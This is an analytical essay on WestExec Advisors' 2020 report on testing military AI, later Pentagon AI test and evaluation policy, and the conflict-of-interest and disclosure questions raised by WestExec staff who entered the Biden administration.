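"Building Trust through Testing" argued mainly that better testing would make people trust AI systems more, so the military would deploy them sooner. Flournoy said that systems without that trust would not be useful. The argument was partly a response to fears inside the Pentagon, which Pinelis described to the panel, that testing would become a "bottleneck". Haines asked whether the Pentagon could test to high standards in a way that "promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it".

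The argument works best for a good system that soldiers distrust. Test results give a commander a reason to use it, and they show its limits, so operators know when to take over. The argument is weaker for a bad system, because honest testing should delay or cancel it. The national AI commission observed that people are prone to trust machines too much as well as too little, and a good test should lower confidence that is too high. The commission's phrase "justified confidence" therefore describes the goal better than "trust" does.

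Later events also count against the idea that a lack of testing holds deployment back. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the most recent public test results for the Maven Smart System date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. The system may have improved a great deal since then. But on the first day of the war with Iran, American forces relied on it to find and rank about 1,000 targets, and Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody can tell how many of its identifications in that campaign were correct. They still argue, much as WestExec did, that operators refuse AI they don't trust. They try to resolve the apparent contradiction by saying that without proper testing, only a few early-adopter offices will use AI. That is plausible for the department as a whole, but such limited adoption offers little protection if the early adopters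 include the people choosing targets.

There is still a good case that the report served safety. If the Pentagon was going to field machine learning anyway, more red-teaming and better test methods would catch some failures before they killed anyone. An appeal to speed was also more likely than an appeal to caution to persuade officials who feared a bottleneck. The client was a funder that said it was concerned about the risks of AI, and it had no product waiting for approval.

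The contrary view is that the report served companies that sell AI to the military. Critics have made part of this case, but about the Pentagon's practices rather than WestExec. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on vendors to assess their own products, which they call a conflict of interest. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, also recommends going beyond vendor-led evaluations, although it sees promise in the Pentagon's work on testing with the company Scale AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

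The objection to WestExec itself is an inference from its business. The firm was helping technology companies sell to the Pentagon while advising the Pentagon on a step those companies had to pass. Faster testing would bring clients such as Shield AI to a production contract sooner, and a new budget for private testing tools would give technology companies something else to sell. No public evidence shows that a client influenced the report, and some of its recommendations would have been unwelcome to a vendor with a weak product, since red teams look for faults. But WestExec kept its client list confidential, so readers in October 2020 could not check who stood to gain.

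The recommendations are sound, but whether they would have favored safety or sales depended largely on who ran the tests and whether that office could reject what it tested. A coordinating body could buy tools from companies and still reach its own verdict if it had its own experts, but if it had money and few experts, it would have to rely on the seller's claims.

### Pentagon testing policy since 2020

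The national AI commission reached similar conclusions five months after WestExec did. It wrote that if AI systems often failed to work as designed, leaders would not adopt them and operators would not use them. It wanted the Pentagon to test continuously, make testing tools more widely available, and update its test ranges. The likeliest explanation for the overlap is that people in a small field were discussing the same ideas. Robert Work of WestExec helped lead the commission, but in the January 2021 draft of its final report, the footnotes to the chapter on confidence do not cite *Building Trust Through Testing*. The commission built the chapter on its own earlier framework, which it dates to July 2020, three months before WestExec's report came out. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was also already working on many of the same problems when WestExec interviewed its officials for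 the report.

Researchers still cite the report. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI in actual use, includes it in the bibliography. The entry lists CSET as the institution behind the report and omits WestExec. The citation is not evidence that the report affected policy.

The National Academies' 2023 review, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, found that the Pentagon and the Air Force still had gaps in their AI-specific test policies. In February 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) issued a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that addressed several of the difficulties described above. The guidebook recommended that test teams take part from the start of development, which would help with the separation between builders and testers, and that they keep evaluating the model as developers refined it. It also recommended formal methods, which use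 mathematical proof to establish some properties of a system and so can supplement physical trials. These recommendations were similar in spirit to the WestExec report, but no public evidence shows that the guidebook drew on it.

Three months later Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office, and gave it seven days to make the change. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Khlaaf said the cut signaled faster adoption without the rigorous processes that had existed since the 1980s.

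Hegseth has instead tried to ease the bottleneck by setting up a team that can waive any requirement not written into law. In January 2026 he said that barriers in testing and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. To finish the 3,000-trial test in the earlier example in that time, testers would have to run 100 trials a day, and the test covers only one kind of failure in one of the models' many uses.

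Officials can share WestExec's premise and still disagree about what to do about it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that the Pentagon considers modern testing crucial to getting equipment to troops faster. WestExec's report proposed gaining that speed by expanding the capacity to test. Hegseth has instead mostly removed requirements. Some of them may well have been useless, but removing them does not help a commander find out whether a model works.

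President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, on AI in national security comes closer to the 2020 recommendations, at least on paper. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, assessed it favorably in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Under Biden, the government had sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. Nguyen wrote that the memorandum brings testing in-house and makes assurance a contract term, supported by standardized methods and a dedicated test range.

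Kane and Chaudhry are more skeptical, because Trump neither named an office to do this work nor directed money to it. In practice, the work has fallen to the Pentagon's responsible AI office, which had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Nguyen describes what the memorandum could achieve, and he too wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. For now the skeptics' case is stronger, because three people cannot test models for the whole department when those models change every few months.

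Congress has authorized a body much like the coordinating body WestExec proposed. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a cross-functional team to evaluate AI, a protected testing environment, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for oversight. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

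## Staff who joined the government, the rules on disclosure, and the firm since 2021

By the summer of 2021, two of the three people who wrote WestExec's testing report were working for President Biden. Haines was director of national intelligence, and Chefitz was special assistant to the under secretary of defense for policy, who held Flournoy's old job. The Intercept counted more than 15 WestExec consultants in the administration less than six months after it began. Four others had served on Biden's transition team.

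The number of WestExec staff who joined the government is high for a firm founded in 2017, partly because the founders had looked for former Obama officials who wanted to serve again. A Democratic president would probably have appointed many of these people wherever they had worked during the Trump years, so the number is better evidence that WestExec recruited well than that it placed anyone in government.

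### Posts with power over defense and technology

Blinken became secretary of state. His department approves arms exports, and his WestExec clients had included Boeing. He brought with him as a senior adviser Julianne Smith, who had also worked for Boeing. David Cohen returned to his old post as deputy director of the CIA. Inglis became national cyber director. Ely Ratner, a former consultant to the firm, took charge of China policy at the Pentagon as assistant secretary for Indo-Pacific security affairs.

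Robert Work took no post in the administration, but he was a WestExec consultant while he was vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which could only make recommendations. Blinken and Haines, by contrast, had left the firm before they took office.

Flournoy stayed at WestExec. She had been a leading candidate for secretary of defense, but Biden nominated Lloyd Austin, a retired general. Austin had never consulted for WestExec, though he and Flournoy were partners in an investment firm.

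### Pine Island Capital Partners

That firm was Pine Island Capital Partners, a private equity company whose management team included John Thain, the last chief executive of Merrill Lynch. Blinken, Flournoy and Austin all owned part of it, according to The Daily Beast's *Firm Tied to Team Biden Looks to Cash In On COVID Response*. Pine Island's website said its Washington partners helped find deals, "win bids" and advise the companies it invested in.

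In September 2020, weeks before the election, Pine Island launched a blank-check company, a shell that raises money from public investors and then looks for a business to buy. It raised $218 million to invest in defense, aerospace and government services. The prospectus promoted the firm's "deeply connected partner group of former U.S. defense and government officials".

These stakes, like Blinken's investments through Ridgeline, created a more direct conflict of interest than consulting did. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) notes that the law generally forbids fees that depend on the award of a government contract, so consultants cannot normally share in a client's success as investors can.

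A Pine Island spokesperson said that all three would sell their stakes if confirmed to positions in the administration. Selling removes the financial interest, but former partners may still have influence. Mandy Smithberger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The Daily Beast that nominees should also disclose their clients and the government programs they had advised on. She wanted "strong firewalls" between officials and the firm. Biden never nominated Flournoy, so the promise to sell did not apply to her.

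### When a consultant has to register as a lobbyist

Smithberger also told Guyer that one of the biggest gaps in ethics law is that strategic consultants do not have to register as lobbyists.

Under the House guidance, a person is a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays, the person makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and lobbying activities take up at least 20 percent of the time the person spends working for that client over any three-month period. A firm that employs such a person must register for that client once its lobbying income from the client exceeds $3,500 in a quarter.

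A lobbying contact is a communication with a "covered" official on a client's behalf about matters such as legislation, policy or a new contract. At the Pentagon, covered officials include senior political appointees and officers at or above the rank of brigadier general or its naval equivalent. Colonels and most career civil servants are not covered, so a consultant could in principle press a client's case every week with the colonel who runs a drone program without making a lobbying contact.

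Work behind the scenes is even less likely to require registration. In an example from the guidance, one lawyer spends 25 percent of their time for a client on lobbying activities but never contacts an official, while a colleague contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of their time for the client on lobbying activities. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so their firm does not have to register for that client even if its income is above the threshold.

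WestExec says it tells clients whom to see but makes no introductions. If so, its staff resemble the lawyer with no contacts. The firm's rule is slightly stricter than the law, which does not treat a simple request for a meeting as a lobbying contact. This is a good defense against a charge of illegal lobbying, but not against Smithberger's objection that the law leaves such work out.

### What the disclosure forms reveal

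Consultants who do not lobby file nothing about their clients until they take a senior government job and fill in a financial disclosure form.

The Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278e* requires a new appointee to name every client that paid more than $5,000 in a calendar year for the appointee's own services, even if the money went to the appointee's firm. The requirement covers the year of filing and the two years before. The appointee describes the work in a few words, such as "legal services", and this part of the form has no column for the amount each client paid.

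Appointees leave out clients whom only their colleagues served, so even 15 forms from one firm would not cover all its clients. The time limit also meant that someone who filed in 2021 did not have to name a client that had paid only in 2018, WestExec's first full year.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Filer's sources of compensation exceeding $5,000 in a year* lets an appointee withhold a client's name only if the law makes the relationship privileged. Presidential nominees also need the ethics office's advance approval. Lawyers can sometimes meet the privilege test, but a consultancy's ordinary promise of secrecy almost certainly does not, which explains why Blinken disclosed clients that WestExec would not name.

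Ratner's form shows how little a disclosure may reveal. He earned $11,450 from WestExec. The Intercept reported that he described his billable hours as being for "background white papers without identified clients" and most of the income as a "passive retainer", so WestExec was apparently paying him mainly to be available. The public cannot tell which companies wanted the papers. If Ratner did not know either, he could hardly have set out to favor them at the Pentagon, but he also could not have recused himself from their business.

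Ratner made more than $400,000 at the Center for a New American Security while he was consulting for WestExec. According to Guyer, defense contractors gave the think tank at least $3.8 million while Flournoy was its chief executive. The think tank is probably the first place to look for any influence of industry money on Ratner.

Cohen's form is not public. The U.S. Code allows the government to withhold the reports of officials at the CIA and several other intelligence agencies if the president finds that publication would compromise the national interest by revealing the official's identity or other sensitive information. Cohen's identity was already public, so the justification presumably rested on other information. A CIA spokesperson declined to tell The Intercept which companies he had worked for at WestExec. His post does not require Senate confirmation, so he did not face the kind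 of written questions that led Haines to name four clients.

Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told The Intercept that the exemption is a problem because the public can't necessarily rely on an agency's internal controls. Her objection applies most strongly to someone like Cohen, whose job was public and whose private clients might have included companies that sell to the CIA.

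### Biden's ethics pledge

On his first day in office, Biden signed Executive Order 13989 to try to stop his appointees from acting on conflicts of interest, which disclosure alone does not prevent. The order required them to pledge that for two years they would not take part in any "particular matter involving specific parties" that was directly and substantially related to a former employer or client. Clients counted only if the appointee had personally served them.

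A Pentagon contract with Shield AI would be a matter of this kind, but a general decision to buy more autonomous drones would not, even though it might be worth more to the company than any one contract. For people who took office in January 2021, the two years ended halfway through Biden's term.

Obama had placed special limits on lobbyists who joined his administration, and in 2020 Guyer asked the Biden campaign whether it would extend those limits to strategic consultants. A spokesperson replied that consulting and lobbying were different, and that there would presumably be no ban on former consultants "since I'm one myself".

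Biden's order also restricted what senior officials could do after leaving government, including some behind-the-scenes work in support of lobbying. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bidenites make soft landing in heart of lucrative war industry*. Older rules still bar former officials from directly lobbying their old agencies, usually for one or two years, but do not stop them from advising companies that lobby those agencies.

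### Did WestExec's connections change any decisions?

William Hartung, a longtime critic of the arms industry, told The Intercept in 2018 that the revolving door "can lead to distorted policy decisions". He argued that former officials use their expertise and contacts to press for policies that serve their own financial interests, and that the practice was spreading to military AI. Hartung and Fisher (2023) wrote in *March of the Four–Stars*, a study of retired generals and admirals, that the revolving door creates the appearance of conflicts of interest and "in some cases the reality".

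Clark was more concerned about people who had gone back into government. She said ethics laws written decades ago were not equipped for a single firm that sends 15 senior officials into one administration, and that the private sector "can in essence co-opt the public sector". The number matters because recusal depends on having someone else to make the decision. If Blinken had stepped aside from a matter involving Boeing, his senior adviser Smith would have had the same reason to do so.

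A White House spokesperson told The Intercept that the appointees were experienced government leaders and that their private work was "part of a broad and diverse skill set". That work may be useful experience, because the Pentagon has trouble buying commercial technology and people who have worked with the sellers may know why. Some of the appointees also earned modest sums at WestExec, such as Smith's $34,000. But the statement does not address Clark's concern about so many officials coming from one firm with secret clients.

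A conflict of interest exists when an official has a private reason to prefer one outcome. To prove that the conflict changed a decision, a reporter would have to identify the client, show that the official took part, and give some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. The reporting by The Intercept, Guyer and The Daily Beast establishes possible conflicts but does not identify a contract, arms sale or policy that a former WestExec consultant decided differently for a client's sake. The lack of such an example is only weak evidence in the officials' favor, because outsiders would struggle to recognize one without knowing the clients.

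The closest Guyer came to describing an attempt at influence was his account of a meeting of the liberal group Foreign Policy for America in January 2019. Blinken and Flournoy chaired it, and the invitation did not mention WestExec. Most of the participants wanted to end all weapons sales to Saudi Arabia because of the war in Yemen. Flournoy argued for conditions on how the weapons could be used. Two of those present said she described this as a compromise that defense contractors wouldn't lobby against. Two people in the room thought she sounded as if she were working for Raytheon, which makes the Patriot missile.

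Flournoy told Guyer that she had distinguished between offensive and defensive weapons, and that Saudi Arabia needed Patriots to protect itself. She said Raytheon "was not being considered as a client at that point" and that her policy views were "solely my own". She would not confirm whether Raytheon had become a client by 2020, though a colleague said WestExec worked for one of the five largest defense contractors. Her position was reasonable, and many people without clients also held it. She failed to persuade the group, which had no power over arms sales.

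Blinken's work for the Biden campaign also overlapped awkwardly with WestExec's business. In April 2020 he explained Biden's China policy in a campaign video while WestExec was advertising help with entering the Chinese market. Chadda replied that volunteering for a campaign is separate from a person's job and "should never be implicated". The campaign told Guyer that Blinken had recused himself from work at WestExec and would take formal leave from August 1. The overlap gave clients a reason to value his advice, but it does not show that any of them shaped the policy.

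For comparison, Campaign Legal Center's *Former Lobbyists Now Have Unlimited Access to Lead the Agencies They Lobbied* (2026) describes a case in which government policy did change. The Biden administration issued a rule to protect miners from silica dust while Palmer, whom Trump later appointed, was working for an industry group. After industry groups sued, Trump's mine safety agency paused enforcement and chose not to defend the rule in court. This does not prove that Palmer's old job caused the change, since the administration was cutting regulations in general. But the case includes an identifiable employer and a reversal that industry wanted, and the published reporting on WestExec contains no comparable sequence.

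### WestExec under Teneo

Teneo, which advises chief executives, bought a minority stake in WestExec in 2021 and a majority stake in June 2022, while many of WestExec's former consultants were in office. Teneo said that WestExec had grown to more than 40 people and would continue as an independent brand. Flournoy, Aguirre and Chadda stayed on as managing partners.

Before the 2020 election, a member of the firm told Guyer how a Biden victory could help business. Companies would ask what the commerce secretary was thinking, the member said, and WestExec could tell them "because we likely have a history with that person". Such access loses much of its value when the other party wins, and Politico reported in 2025 that WestExec had lost several well-known clients since Trump returned to office.

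WestExec has since recruited prominent Republicans. In June 2025, the firm announced that Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had become a principal (WestExec Advisors, 2025). Thornberry led the committee when Congress used the defense authorization act for 2016 to make it easier to move prototypes into production. In June 2026, the firm hired Emma Doyle, a former White House deputy chief of staff.

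The firm has also hired people who know how the Pentagon gets and spends its money. Shawn Barnes, who joined in August 2024, had been the Air Force's budget liaison to Congress, according to WestExec Advisors (2024). Someone with that experience could help a company with a working prototype get its own line in the budget. At least five retired generals became principals between January 2025 and July 2026, including Kenneth McKenzie, the former head of US Central Command.

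WestExec now advertises its work for technology companies more openly than it did at its launch. Its home page offers "Public Sector, Commercial, and International Growth Strategy for Emerging Technology Companies". The firm also helps investors. When McKenzie joined in March 2026, Chadda said WestExec was well placed to help private capital find and assess specific opportunities in defense technology, according to the firm. WestExec could therefore advise a startup and its potential investors at the same time, which would be a conflict between private clients even if no official were involved.

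The home page also lists "Government Stakeholder Mapping and Engagement" as a service, and in July 2026 WestExec Advisors used the term "government affairs" for part of its business. Companies often use that term for work that includes lobbying. "Engagement" suggests something more active than telling a client whom to call, though neither term shows that WestExec has started to lobby. If its advisers contact covered officials themselves, the firm will have to apply the registration test to each client.

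At least one adviser has worked for WestExec and the Pentagon at the same time. The Export-Import Bank's biography, *Linda Lourie*, describes Lourie as a senior adviser to WestExec and a consultant to the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which tries to attract private investment to technologies the military needs. She also ran her own advisory business for startups, hedge funds and venture capital firms. She was well qualified for the Pentagon role, having been general counsel of the Defense Innovation Unit and worked at the White House on replacing Chinese investment in American startups.

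Even so, her position was harder to defend than that of someone who leaves a consultancy before joining the government. A startup could pay for her advice while she was advising an office that might help it raise money. The biography names no clients, so it is unclear whether she ever had such a conflict of interest.

### New firms started by Biden officials

Biden appointees have since followed WestExec into the business. In June 2025, less than six months after leaving the Pentagon, Austin announced a strategic consultancy called Clarion Strategies. Responsible Statecraft reported that its pitch to clients mentioned AI and unmanned systems. Ratner and Julianne Smith joined him, so two former WestExec consultants now work for a competitor. Doug Bush, who had run Army acquisition, started a firm that advises on government contracting. Brett McGurk, Biden's chief Middle East adviser, went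 to Lux Capital, an investor in Anduril.

Trump had made these moves easier by revoking Biden's order. Rob Kelner, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, called the revocation "a huge favor for Biden administration political appointees".

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, wrote to Austin on June 30, 2025. They reminded him of his 2021 statement that he had "no intent to be a lobbyist", and asked him to reconsider or at least disclose Clarion's clients and contracts. As long as Clarion does not lobby, no general rule requires it to disclose them. If Austin returned to a senior government post, he would have to name the clients he had served himself, but only those that had paid more than $5,000 in a year during the period covered by his disclosure form.
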